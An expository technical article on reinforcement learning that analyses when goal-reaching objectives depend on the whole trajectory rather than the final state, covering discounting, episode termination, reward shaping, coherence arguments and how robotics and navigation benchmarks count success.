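# Hidden dependence on the trajectory in goal-reaching objectives

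## Target states, and why goal-reaching agents seem to value only states

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the *agent*, learns by trial and error to maximize its total *reward*, a numerical signal. At any moment the agent is in some *state*, such as a delivery robot's position in a warehouse. It picks an *action*, the environment moves to a new state (often with some chance involved), and the agent receives a reward. A *policy* is the agent's rule for picking actions. The rule usually depends only on the current state, though in principle it can depend on everything that has happened so far. One run from a starting state to an end is an *episode*, and its full sequence of states and actions is the *trajectory*, or history.

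The score of an episode is its *return*, the sum of the rewards, each weighted by a discount factor γ raised to the number of steps elapsed:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. A reward counts for less with each step of delay unless γ = 1, in which case delay has no effect. Training adjusts the policy to increase the average return.

An ordinary agent has one task, fixed by its reward function. A goal-conditioned agent takes a target as an extra input, so the same policy can drive a robot to the loading dock in the morning and to the charging station at night. The target is often a state. In *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Normalizing Flows* (2026), for example, the set of goals is identical to the set of states, and the reward depends only on the current state and the goal. Designers usually either reward the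 agent only on arrival or give it a constant penalty at every step until it arrives. Both schemes appear in *First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (2025).

Suppose the robot can reach a loading dock by two routes. The short one takes 5 steps and works 90% of the time; otherwise the robot falls at step 5 into a pit it cannot leave. The long one takes 20 steps and always works. Once the robot is at the dock, it is in the same state whichever route it took.

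It is natural to conclude that this agent values where it ends up and treats everything on the way as a means. The target is a state and the reward depends on the state. With a reward on arrival only, the set-up in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), all failed trajectories have the same total, however they failed. The published scores point the same way, since many benchmarks report success as a 0 or a 1. (The training signal may be something else. *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation* (2026) mentions the 0-or-1 habit and then adopts a reward of −1 for every step short of the goal.)

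If the natural conclusion is right, the robot should take the long route. With the dock valued at 1 and the pit at 0, the short route is worth 0.9 and the long route is worth 1. The robot should make the same choice even if the long route took 2,000 steps.

### What a utility can be about

A *utility function* assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility picks the action with the highest average utility, weighting each outcome by its probability. This definition leaves open what counts as an outcome, and talk of agents "valuing states" tends to conflate three answers. A *final-state utility* depends only on the state when the episode ends. A *sum of state rewards* assigns a number to every state the agent passes through and adds them up. A *history-based utility* may depend on anything in the trajectory, including the order of events and the agent's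 own actions.

Two steps are enough to distinguish a sum of per-step rewards from a history-based utility. The robot starts in a corridor beside the dock, and at each step it can stay put or move between the two. There is no discounting. The sum adds 1 for every step that ends with the robot in the dock. An example history-based utility is 1 if the robot goes to the dock and comes back, and 0 otherwise.

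| Position after step 1, then step 2 | Final-state utility | Sum of state rewards | History-based utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| dock, dock | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| corridor, dock | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| dock, corridor | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| corridor, corridor | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each reward in the sum depends on a single state, but the total depends on the whole trajectory. "Dock, dock" and "corridor, dock" end in the same place but score 2 and 1, so no function of the final state can reproduce the column. "Corridor, dock" and "dock, corridor" score the same, although only the first ends at the target. The sum measures *dwell time*, the number of steps the agent spends in the goal state. An agent whose reward depends only on the current state can therefore value more than the final state.

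Rewards on states cannot express the visit-and-return utility, because no choice of rewards for the two states makes "dock, corridor" the single best trajectory. Without discounting, it always ties with "corridor, dock", which contains the same states. With discounting, it beats "corridor, dock" only if the dock has the larger reward, and then staying in the dock is better still. Rewarding moves instead of positions would fix this example (with a reward of 1 for leaving the dock), but not every example. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, proved that for some combinations of task and environment, no Markov reward, meaning one that depends only on the agent's most recent experience, expresses the task.

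Without that restriction, a sum of rewards can express any utility function over histories. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows how to do this by setting the reward at each step to the utility of the history with that step minus the utility of the history without it. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, but computing them generally requires a complete memory of the past. Saying that an agent maximises a sum of rewards is therefore informative only if the speaker also limits what each reward may depend on.

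*Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) arranges the domains by strictness. The agent has preferences over lotteries of trajectories, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. These preferences are assumed to satisfy the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, the standard conditions for preferences to amount to maximising expected utility. The agent can compare any two lotteries (completeness), and if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C (transitivity). If a lottery ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it (continuity). Mixing a third lottery into two others in the same proportion never reverses the agent's preference between them (independence).

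With only these axioms, every trajectory can have a utility of its own, unrelated to the others. Further conditions then narrow things down:

- *Memorylessness*: the past does not change how the agent ranks possible futures. The utility becomes a reward for each transition plus a multiplier on everything that follows. A discount factor is one such multiplier.
- *Additivity*, which is stronger: all the multipliers can be 1, and what remains is a plain sum of rewards.
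- *Path-obliviousness*, stronger again: among other things, any two trajectories with the same start and the same end are equally good. The utility of going from s to s′ is then φ(s′) − φ(s), for some function φ of states.

Since the agent cannot change where it started, the path-oblivious case is a final-state utility in all but name.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give chess, tennis and freestyle swimming as examples of activities where only the final result matters, and contrast them with gymnastics, figure skating and diving, where the manner of the performance counts. Freestyle swimming fits the first group poorly, because every swimmer who finishes a race ends up at the wall, and they are ranked by when they touched it. Arrival time, like dwell time, depends on the trajectory. Adding a clock to the state would make arrival time part of the final state, but the swimmer's position in the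 pool is not enough. It is easy to overlook this dependence on the trajectory, and the same mistake is easy to make with goal-reaching agents.

### Any behaviour maximises some utility over histories

This matters because people in AI safety draw large conclusions from the word "utility". They start from a family of results known as coherence arguments. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) illustrates these with an agent that prefers apples to pears, pears to quinces and quinces to apples. The agent will pay a little for each swap, and will end up with the fruit it began with and less money. An agent can rule out every loss of this kind only if its preferences fit some utility function. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, used this to argue that strong enough optimisation will weed out such failures wherever humans could foresee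 them, so very capable agents will look coherent to us.

Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, replied that if outcomes are whole histories, looking like a utility maximiser doesn't constrain behaviour. For any policy, let U(h, a) be 1 if the policy would take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows the policy scores 1 at every step, which is the maximum, so the policy maximises U. A robot therefore maximises some such U whether it drives to the dock, circles the dock until its battery dies, or lies on the warehouse floor and twitches.

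*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) had already used a similar construction. It collects all the histories that count as well-behaved into a set H, and rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history belongs to H. The two versions can give different results once episodes can end. Suppose a policy switches the robot off at step 3, but has it twitch from then on if it is still running. A robot that obeys earns 3 points under U. A robot that refuses to switch off loses the point for step 3, but then twitches for ten more steps, as the policy prescribes, and finishes with 12, so the policy no longer maximises U. Rewarding membership in H fixes this if H contains only histories in which the robot has never departed from the policy, because a single departure then forfeits every later reward. The rule for ending an episode therefore affects which behaviour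 is optimal, even in a construction built to make any behaviour optimal.

AI Impacts accepts that any behaviour is consistent with coherence, but thinks the argument still has some force. An agent that sometimes pushes for a thing and sometimes against it changes the world less than one that settles on a direction. An agent that already has preferences therefore faces some pressure to become more coherent and probably more goal-directed, though this pressure may be too weak to matter much. A different reply is that nobody would train a twitching robot, because developers grade their systems on results, and such training will penalise running in circles. This is a fair point, but it relies on how systems are trained rather than following from the axioms, and it depends on what the training objective actually measures.

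The claim is no longer trivial when its domain is restricted. Wentworth and Lorell (2024), in *A simple toy coherence theorem*, consider a deterministic world in which only the state at a final time T has value. Suppose the robot can get from any room to any other in a single step, and its policy is always to stay where it is. For that policy to be optimal, the room it starts in must be at least as valuable as every other room. Since this holds for every starting room, the policy is optimal only in the trivial case where all the rooms have equal value.

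That proof depends on the rewards at earlier steps being zero. If the theorist can choose those rewards freely, any policy is optimal for some choice of them, because the theorist can reward whatever the policy does at each step by enough to outweigh all future rewards. So the claim that an agent maximises utility rules out some behaviour if utility depends only on the final state, but rules out none if utility can be any function of the history.

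### Ngo's two definitions and a footnote

In *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), Richard Ngo broadly agreed with Shah and tried to work out what coherence over time could mean. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms concern preferences at a single moment, so Ngo proposed two ways to extend them to behaviour. In the first, the outcomes are *world-states*, snapshots of the universe at an instant. An agent is coherent if a fixed assignment of values to states explains its choices, where being in a state is worth that state's own value plus the expected worth of the best course of action from there. In the second, the outcomes are *world-trajectories*, the possible ways the universe could play out from beginning to end. By Shah's argument, no set of choices can be incoherent under this second definition.

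Ngo's test case is a traveller who pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If we consider only preferences over world-states, the traveller is like the fruit-swapper, back at the start and $150 poorer. But the traveller may have preferences over world-trajectories and value the round trip itself.

The world-state definition fails to capture some ordinary goals, though it looks like the better one at first. Suppose an author wants to write a book that at least one person reads in every year of the next thousand. No snapshot of the world settles whether the author succeeded, since the records of who read what may have been lost or faked. Shah gave Ngo the example of a musician who wants to play a great song in full, and who would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest. Ngo adds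 Eric Drexler's idea of AI services with bounds on the time and resources they use, because individual world-states cannot express such bounds either. The definition can also be too broad. The traveller never returns to quite the same state, having grown older, perhaps sunburned, with new memories. If differences that small make for different states, the definition excludes nothing.

The world-state definition also differs from a final-state utility. It gives each state a value, which the agent collects at every step. The total is a sum of state rewards, and the example of the robot in the corridor showed that such a sum depends on the trajectory. "Preferences over states" in Ngo's sense are therefore not the same as preferences about how things end, though the phrase is easy to misread that way.

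In a note later added at the top of the post, Ngo stands by its broad thrust but is no longer confident that the two definitions are useful. For goal-reaching agents, the most telling passage is a footnote to the world-state definition, where Ngo assumes an infinite time horizon and no discounting because removing either one "leads to weird behaviour which I don't want to dig into". Ngo reasons that whether we expect AI behaviour to be coherent over the next few centuries should depend little on whether we model the universe as finite or infinite.

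That may well be true of a universe, but both of Ngo's assumptions fail for the systems that look most like agents with preferences over states, such as robots trained to reach a dock. The objective in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Normalizing Flows* sums rewards up to a last step T and multiplies the reward at step t by γᵗ. *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a discount factor strictly below 1 and tests its agents over a fixed number of steps. An agent succeeds if it reaches the goal region at least once, whatever it does afterwards.

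If the robot receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays at the dock, forever and without discounting, its total reward grows without limit on either route, and the 15 extra steps of the long route make no difference. With a finite horizon or discounted rewards, those 15 steps can determine which route is better. Whether an agent told to reach a state has a utility over states therefore depends on details that the instruction "go to the dock" leaves out: the discount factor, the penalty for each step, the time limit, what ends the episode, and when success is checked.

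## How to test whether an objective depends only on the final state

The name of a task rarely gives all the rules that affect its score. The Farama Foundation's *Four Rooms*, a small maze for testing agents, has the instruction "reach the goal". The reward for getting there is 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit), so an agent that dawdles gets less for ending up on the same square. Testing for dependence on the trajectory therefore starts with an inventory of everything that can change the score:

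- Which states count as the goal, and how close is close enough. In FetchReach, a robot-arm task from the Farama Foundation, the tip of the arm must come within 0.05 m of the target. *Goal Sets, Not Goal States* (2026) defines a goal by choosing some coordinates of the state and ignoring the rest, so a block can be in the right place whichever way it faces.
- The reward at each step. FetchReach has a version in which every step costs the arm its remaining distance from the target.
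- The discount factor, which belongs to the objective and not to the physics of the robot.
- The termination rule. Four Rooms ends when the agent reaches the goal. Reacher, another arm task from the Farama Foundation, never terminates.
- The time limit. Reacher stops after 50 steps by default.
- The success measure in evaluation, which may differ from the training objective. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), an episode succeeds if the robot meets the success condition at any step, but the robot never sees this measure during training.

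*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) defines the return of an episode that ends in state s_T after T steps as the sum of the discounted per-step rewards plus γ^T g(s_T), where g is the reward for the final state. This return can depend on the trajectory through the per-step rewards, and also through T if episodes vary in length.

The training objective and each evaluation measure need separate tests. *What Matters in RL-Based Methods for Object-Goal Navigation?* (2025) uses several measures to score robots that search for an object. One is the robot's distance from the object at the end, which depends only on the final state. Another weights success by the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path the robot took, so it also depends on the trajectory.

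### The pair test

Once the inventory is done, the next step is to look for two trajectories that are possible in the environment and have the same start and final state but different scores. One such pair proves that the objective depends on more than the final state, because a function of the final state gives each state only one score.

If no two trajectories from a given start reach the same final state with different scores, the score is a final-state utility. To construct it, take each state in which an episode can end, pick any trajectory from that start that ends there, and let U of that state be the trajectory's score. Any such trajectory will do, since they all score the same. So score = U(final state) for every trajectory from that start. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) uses the same logic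 to work out what a learned reward function can safely be used for: one thing determines another only if equal values of the first always come with equal values of the second.

According to MiniHack's *Reward Function* page, a player in this dungeon game by default gets 1 for reaching the staircase down and loses 0.01 for each step on which the game's timer doesn't advance, such as walking into a wall. Without discounting, a player who walks straight to the staircase scores 1, while a player who bumps into one wall on the way scores 0.99, although both finish on the same staircase. The game clock can also show the same time for both, so adding it to the state wouldn't tell them apart.

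A practical way to find pairs of trajectories with the same final state is to edit a successful one by adding a pause, a detour or a loop, or by having the agent visit the goal, leave and come back. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026) prove in *ProCredit* that adding a turn that leaves the state unchanged delays every later reward by one turn, and so reduces the return by 1 − γ times the discounted value of those rewards. At γ = 0.95, each pause reduces the discounted value of later rewards by 5%, and at γ = 1 it doesn't change the return.

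The closest published counterpart to the pair test is in *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022), which calls a reward function "finitely conservative" if any two finite trajectories with the same start, end and length have the same return. The paper adds the equal-length requirement, which the pair test lacks, because with discounting almost no reward function would qualify otherwise. The requirement makes sense for studying when two reward functions are equivalent, but here it would miss dependence on episode length, the most common kind. Running the test both with and without the requirement is still useful. If an objective passes only with it, the score depends on the final state and the length of the episode, and on nothing else in the trajectory.

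The result also depends on the environment and on how we describe its states. If a building has only one way to the dock and the robot can't pause, every successful trajectory has the same length, so a step penalty produces no pair with the same final state but different scores. If the building has a second door, such a pair may appear. But if the state includes a battery that loses one unit of charge per step, two robots that reach the dock at different times finish in different states, and the pair disappears even though the step penalty hasn't changed.

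### When the dependence affects choices

A pair of trajectories that end in the same state but get different scores shows that the trajectory affects the score, but not necessarily what the agent does. The loading-dock robot can show the difference. It has the same two routes as before, a short one with a 10% risk of ending in the pit and a long one that is certain to reach the dock. It always starts from the same place and can pause on the way. The baseline for comparison is the final-state utility that the instruction suggests, which is 1 for the dock and 0 for anywhere else, so each policy's value is its probability of ending at the dock.

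In the weakest case, the scores of individual trajectories change but the average score of each policy does not. Suppose a door near the start is open or shut after the first step with equal probability, whatever the robot does, and the reward goes up by 0.1 if it is open and down by 0.1 if it is shut. The door is always shut by the end of the episode. Two trajectories to the dock can differ in reward by 0.2, so the objective fails the pair test. But the door's average contribution is zero for every policy, so the robot has no reason to act differently. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change S′-redistribution, which moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average.

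In a stronger case, the ranking of policies changes. The sign of this is a pair of policies that have the same chance of ending in each state but different average scores. Every final-state utility would rank those two equally, so none can reproduce the ranking. If there is no such pair of policies, some final-state utility gives every policy's average score exactly. (This holds because the robot can also choose between policies at random, and its average score is then the corresponding mixture of theirs.)

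In the strongest case, the policy with the highest average score is no longer optimal under the yardstick.

The Four Rooms reward can illustrate both stronger cases. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) uses the same formula with a limit of 324 steps. We can give the robot that reward, with 0 for the pit, and add a third route that takes 60 steps and works 91% of the time.

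| Route | Chance of ending at the dock | Average score, limit 324 | Average score, limit 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short (5 steps) | 0.90 | 0.888 | 0.860 |
| Long (20 steps) | 1.00 | 0.944 | 0.820 |
| Third (60 steps) | 0.91 | 0.758 | 0.419 |

With a limit of 324, the long route still ranks first, but the short route now ranks above the third route. If someone blocks the long route, the robot therefore takes the short one, even though the third is more likely to succeed. With a limit of 100, the short route ranks first. Every route fits easily within either limit, but the limit still affects the ranking because it determines the penalty for each step. The robot switches to the short route once the limit drops below 140.

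Only changes in the ranking or in the best policy can affect a choice. A change in the best policy also changes the ranking, but the table shows that the ranking can change while the best policy stays the same. A score that depends on the path is therefore not enough to show that the agent cares about the path.

### Discounting with a fixed episode length

Discounting looks like an obvious source of dependence on time, but there is a common case in which it has no effect on choice. Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems*, consider episodes that always last H steps and give a single reward at the last step, 1 if the agent met its objective and 0 if not. Their Theorem 3 is that

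average discounted return = γ^H × probability of meeting the objective

Every reward before step H is zero, and the reward at step H always has the weight γ^H. Since γ^H is the same positive number for every policy, multiplying by it can't change how the policies rank.

Suppose every episode lasts 50 steps, the robot stays at the dock once it gets there, and γ = 0.99. The robot receives its reward at step 50 whether it arrives at step 5 or step 20, so discounting multiplies the scores of both routes by the same factor, γ⁵⁰ ≈ 0.605. The short route scores 0.545 and the long route 0.605. At γ = 0.9 the scores shrink to about 0.0046 and 0.0052, but the long route still scores higher by the same ratio. The pair test also finds no dependence on the trajectory.

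The theorem applies only if episodes have a fixed length and the reward comes solely at the last step. Reacher's 50-step episodes meet the first condition, but the reward must also meet the second. If reaching the dock ends the episode, the discount factor's exponent becomes the arrival time, so earlier success counts for more.

The theorem also doesn't restrict what the objective can be about. Adalat and colleagues write theirs in a logic that describes whole episodes, and one of their examples is to reach a target while avoiding collisions throughout. If the objective is to reach the dock without ever touching a shelf, two robots can finish in the same spot, yet one scores γ^H and the other scores 0 because it touched a shelf on the way. Fixing the episode length removes the effect of discounting, but it doesn't remove any dependence on the trajectory that is already in the success condition.

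### Progress rewards that add up to a final-state score

The opposite disguise is also common: rewards that seem to be about the journey but, without discounting, depend only on where it ends. The driving simulator MetaDrive, for example, includes a reward for the distance the car has moved along its lane since the previous step. In general, let Φ be a number that measures how good each state is, and let the reward for a step be Φ(next state) − Φ(state). Over a whole episode with γ = 1, every intermediate value enters once with a plus and once with a minus, which leaves

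Φ(final state) − Φ(start)

Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Since the start is fixed, the total is a final-state utility.

Now suppose the robot starts 3 metres from the dock and can move up to 2 metres per step, and Φ is minus its distance to the dock. If it goes to the dock as fast as it can and waits there, Φ goes −3, −1, 0, 0. If it stays still for the first step and then moves to the dock, Φ can go −3, −3, −2, 0. Both trajectories end at the dock after three steps.

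| | Rewards at steps 1, 2, 3 | Total at γ = 1 | Total at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurries, then waits | 2, 1, 0 | 3 | 2 + 0.9 + 0 = 2.90 |
| Waits, then hurries | 0, 1, 2 | 3 | 0 + 0.9 + 1.62 = 2.52 |

At γ = 0.9 the two trajectories have different returns, even though they have the same length. Each intermediate value is added at one step and subtracted at the next, when the weight is 10% smaller, so the intermediate values no longer cancel. In effect, the objective penalizes the robot at each intermediate step by a tenth of its remaining distance, discounted.

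The standard repair with discounting is to use rewards of the form γΦ(next state) − Φ(state). Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that adding such rewards to an objective does not change its optimal policies. The extra γ makes the intermediate terms cancel again, so the discounted total is γ^T Φ(final state) − Φ(start), which is 3 for both robots in the table.

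The repaired formula still contains T, which drops out here only because Φ is 0 at the dock. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, explain that Φ must be 0 in every state that ends an episode, or the added rewards could change which policy is best. If falling into the pit ends the episode, Φ must also be 0 there, and a robot that falls in collects the same total of 3 as one that reaches the dock. The repaired rewards can safely be added to another objective, but by themselves they don't favour the dock over the pit.

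Bonuses for individual steps can mislead an agent that is still learning, even if they don't change how the objective ranks policies. Khabibullaev and Dandekar trained agents to cross a grid with a line of lava in it. Halfway along the path, a step into the lava gave a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Entering the lava never gives a net benefit over a whole episode, but adding these bonuses more than doubled the number of deaths early in training.

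A small change to a progress reward is enough to stop the cancellation even at γ = 1. Suppose the robot gets 1 point for each metre it moves forward and loses nothing for moving back. It earns another point each time it backs up a metre and comes forward again, so two trajectories to the dock can differ by as many points as the episode length allows. Khabibullaev and Dandekar tried a bonus of this kind in 20 training runs, and none of the agents learned the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns of the same problem in rewards that language models write, where bonuses that repeat at every step can favour longer trajectories or delay the end of the episode.

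Ma and colleagues have the best evidence of how discounting affects progress rewards in practice. They train language models to carry out tasks across several apps, such as moving a wake-up alarm and switching off the others. Automatic checks on the final state determine whether the model has succeeded. During training, the researchers rerun these checks after every turn and reward the change in the fraction passed. Without discounting (γ = 1), the total reward depends only on the first and last fractions and on final success, so it is a final-state utility with partial credit. They prove that the partial credit doesn't change the best policies if some policy is certain to complete the task. If none is, a model may accept a lower chance of full success in return for more partial completion.

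Ma and colleagues then discounted the credit for each turn at γ = 0.95. The models learned to take fewer turns, but they also completed fewer tasks. Success rates dropped by about 3 percentage points for a 4-billion-parameter model, 10 for a 9-billion-parameter model and 13 for a 35-billion-parameter model, though the smallest drop is little more than the spread between training runs. On the hardest tasks, the 9-billion-parameter model went from an average of 31 turns to 24, and its success rate fell from 19% to 10%. Success still depended only on the final state, but the training signal now favoured short trajectories, and the models cut steps that the hard tasks needed.

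### The robot under common specifications

The table below applies the three checks to the loading-dock robot, which chooses between the two original routes. Unless a row lists a different value or rule, γ is 1 and the episode ends when the robot reaches the dock or the pit.

| Specification | Same final state, different scores? | Ranking changes? | Best policy changes? | Route with the higher score |
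|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for being at the dock at the end | no | no | no | long |
| The same, plus the random reward for the door | yes | no | no | long |
| 1 for being at the dock at step 50, when every episode ends; γ = 0.99 | no | no | no | long |
| 1 on arrival; γ = 0.999 | yes | yes | no | long |
| 1 on arrival; γ = 0.99 | yes | yes | yes | short |
| −1 per step | yes | yes | yes | short |
| −1 per step, but the pit doesn't end the episode; limit of 200 steps | yes | yes | no | long |
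| 1 for touching the dock at any time in 50 steps, with freedom to leave | yes | yes | no | long |
| Undiscounted progress towards the dock | no | no | no | long |
| 1 for being at the dock at the end; limit of 10 steps | no | no | no | short |

In the rows where the ranking changes but the best policy doesn't, the robot still takes the safe route. With a reward on arrival and γ = 0.999, for instance, the objective now ranks not pausing on the way above pausing.

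In the last row, the objective passes every check, yet the robot takes the short, risky route. A robot on the long route is only halfway along it after 10 steps, so it ends on the warehouse floor, which is worth 0. The short route is also better by the yardstick, because under this limit it has a 90% chance of ending at the dock and the long route has none. A deadline can make an agent hurry even when its score depends only on the final state, because the deadline determines which final states the agent can reach.

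## When success is counted and what ends the episode

As the last table showed, rewarding the robot for being at the dock at step 50 passes the pair test, while rewarding it for touching the dock at any point in the same 50 steps fails. Only the moment of checking is different. Researchers use four main rules for counting success:

- The *last-step rule* gives 1 if the agent is in the goal when the episode ends.
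- The *any-time rule* gives 1 if the agent is in the goal at any step.
- The *k-in-a-row rule* gives 1 if the agent stays in the goal for k consecutive steps at some point.
- The *dwell-time rule* gives a point for every step the agent spends in the goal.

The table compares them on six-step episodes that start in the corridor beside the dock. C is the corridor, D is the dock, and k = 3.

| Position after steps 1 to 6 | Last step | Any time | Three in a row | Dwell time |
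|---|---|---|---|---|
| C C C C C C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C D C C C C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| D D D C C C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| C C C C C D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| C C C D D D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

Only the last-step rule passes the pair test. Under the any-time rule, a robot that touched the dock at step 2 scores 1 and a robot that never touched it scores 0, even if both finish in the corridor. A final-state utility can reproduce those scores only if the state also includes a bit that turns on at the first touch and stays on.

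The other two rules can also give different scores to robots that finish at the dock. If one arrives at step 6 and another at step 4, they score 0 and 1 under the three-in-a-row rule, and 1 and 3 under the dwell-time rule. One bit is not enough here, so the state needs a counter. *Vegetable Peeling* (2024) describes a robot hand with the same problem. It has to turn an object to within 0.2 radians of a target orientation and hold it with all its fingertips for 8 steps in a row. Without the 8-step requirement, the hand could swing back and forth around the target because of delays and noise. With the requirement, the hand's observations no longer contained everything relevant to success, so the researchers added the number of consecutive successful steps so far, divided by 8.

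Under the any-time rule, two robots that both finish at the dock both succeed, whatever routes they took. The earlier trajectory changes the result only when an agent reaches the goal but is not there at the last step. For the same set of episodes, the any-time success rate is therefore at least as high as the last-step rate, and the difference is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but did not end there.

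Now suppose the loading-dock robot has 50 steps and stays at the dock once it arrives. Under the last-step rule, the any-time rule and a ten-in-a-row rule, the short route scores 0.9 and the long route 1. Under the dwell-time rule, the short route earns 46 points if it works, or 41.4 on average, and the long route earns 31. The robot should then take the short route despite the risk, and the long route is better only if episodes last more than 154 steps.

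The any-time rule does not affect the robot's choice of route, but it can change what the robot does after arriving. Suppose the designer adds a reward of 0.1 for ending the episode at the charging station, and the robot has time to get there from the dock. Staying at the dock earns 1 under either rule. Reaching the dock and then leaving for the charger earns 0.1 under the last-step rule but 1.1 under the any-time rule.

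### What benchmarks count

ManiSkill, a simulator for robot manipulation tasks, keeps running after a success and records two rates: success_once, the share of episodes that succeed at any point, and success_at_end, the share that are successful at the final step. Its *Setup* page for learning from recorded demonstrations states that success_once is generally the only metric that matters there and the one that research with ManiSkill typically reports. The *Setup* page for reinforcement learning defines the same two metrics without ranking them.

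Metaworld, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, uses only the any-time rule. According to its *Evaluation* page, an agent succeeds if the success flag is 1 at any point in the episode, and the sample code ends the episode at the first success. Running that code therefore doesn't show whether the agent would have maintained its success. *SOLE-R1* also counts momentary successes, such as briefly lifting an object, and describes this as consistent with earlier work on robots that learn manipulation by trial and error.

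The any-time rule is common but not universal, even among users of the same simulator. The original *ManiSkill* (2021) benchmark required a robot to open a drawer to 90% of its range and then keep it still for a period. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026), which also uses ManiSkill, counts a success only if the robot is holding the right object at the end of the episode. Success rates from two papers may therefore measure different things.

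Navigation research took a stricter view early on. *Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2017) introduced a benchmark in which an agent follows written directions through a building and succeeds if it chooses to stop less than 3 metres from the goal. The paper describes stopping as a fundamental part of the task, because it demonstrates understanding and frees the agent to do something else at the goal. It also reports an "oracle" success rate, which applies the any-time rule by scoring the agent as if it had stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal.

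The last-step rule can also apply to language-model agents that operate software. Ma and colleagues, for example, judged success in their app tasks by the final state. A model that switches off the wrong alarm and then restores it gets the same verdict as one that never touched it. But if a model sends an email by mistake, the sent message remains in the final state, where a check can find it. The last-step rule can therefore account for past actions only to the extent that the computer records them.

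### Gaps between reaching the goal and ending there

*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Qi and Wu, 2023) compared the two rates for four leading navigation methods and found differences of up to 9%. The gap persists with stronger models. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) built a navigation system around OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and ran it on 50 episodes. The system entered the goal region in 31 episodes but ended there in only 26.

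Their comparison with published results includes gaps of 4 to almost 23 percentage points. ETPNav and AgenticNav with Gemini 2.5 Pro both entered the goal region in 63% of episodes from the same pool of 100. ETPNav ended there in 58% and AgenticNav in 49%, so the two systems tie if success means entering the region but differ by 9 points if it means ending there.

An agent can end an episode in the goal region without detecting that it has arrived. Of the 26 successful episodes, the system chose to stop in 18. In the other 8, it ran out of steps while in the goal region, and in one of these it was 0.68 metres from the goal and still trying to move forward. Dai and colleagues therefore also report a success rate of 36% that counts only deliberate stops. This stricter measure fails the pair test if the state is just the agent's position, because an agent that chooses to stop can finish on the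 same spot as one that runs out of steps.

Robots that handle objects can lose a success in more ways. The most obvious is dropping the object. On the real three-fingered robots in *Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning on Real-Robot Hardware* (Gürtler, Blaes and colleagues, 2023), dropping a cube often undoes all the progress in an episode. But drops explain little of the gap in the most detailed published breakdown, which comes from *ManiSkill-HAB* (Shukla, Tao and Su, 2024). Shukla, Tao and Su trained a simulated household robot to pick up and place objects and to open and close a fridge and a drawer. They ran 1,000 episodes for each combination of task and object, and used the simulator's records to classify what happened in each one.

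| Task | Success at any time | Success at the last step | Exceeded the force limit after succeeding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up objects, familiar apartments | 81.8% | 73.4% | 8.1% |
| Open drawer, familiar apartments | 84.9% | 84.9% | 0% |
| Open fridge, familiar apartments | 83.4% | 82.2% | 1.2% |
| Open fridge, new apartments | 88.1% | 37.3% | 50.8% |
| Close fridge, familiar apartments | 86.8% | 25.0% | 61.8% |

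The robot's collisions account for almost the whole gap. The simulator adds up the force of every collision in the episode, and the robot fails once the total passes a limit, which is 10,000 newtons for doors and drawers. In most of the fridge-closing episodes, the robot shut the door, came to rest, and then kept colliding with things until the total passed the limit. When the robot picked up objects, it succeeded and then permanently dropped the object in only 0.2% of episodes.

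In apartments the robot had never seen, its any-time success rate at opening the fridge rose slightly, but its last-step rate fell by more than half. The choice of policies may have contributed to this difference. Shukla and colleagues kept the version of each policy with the highest any-time rate, and this selection did not favour robots that behaved well after succeeding.

These figures also show that counting success at the last step doesn't guarantee a final-state utility. The success condition includes the total collision force, so two robots can finish in the same pose with different scores, as with the earlier rule against touching a shelf. The objective passes the pair test only if the state includes the running total of force.

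More recent work has also found large gaps. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari et al., 2026) turns videos of a task into rules about the order and timing of events, and rewards a robot for following them. Across four manipulation tasks, robots trained this way succeeded at some point in 85.8% of episodes and were still successful at the end in 67.0%. Robots with a standard hand-written reward scored 81.5% and 59.5%, and robots with a reward program written by a language model scored 65.0% and 42.3%. *Video2STL* ranked first on both measures, but with each of the three methods, robots had succeeded but were no longer successful at the end in roughly a fifth of all episodes.

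### Training an agent to stay

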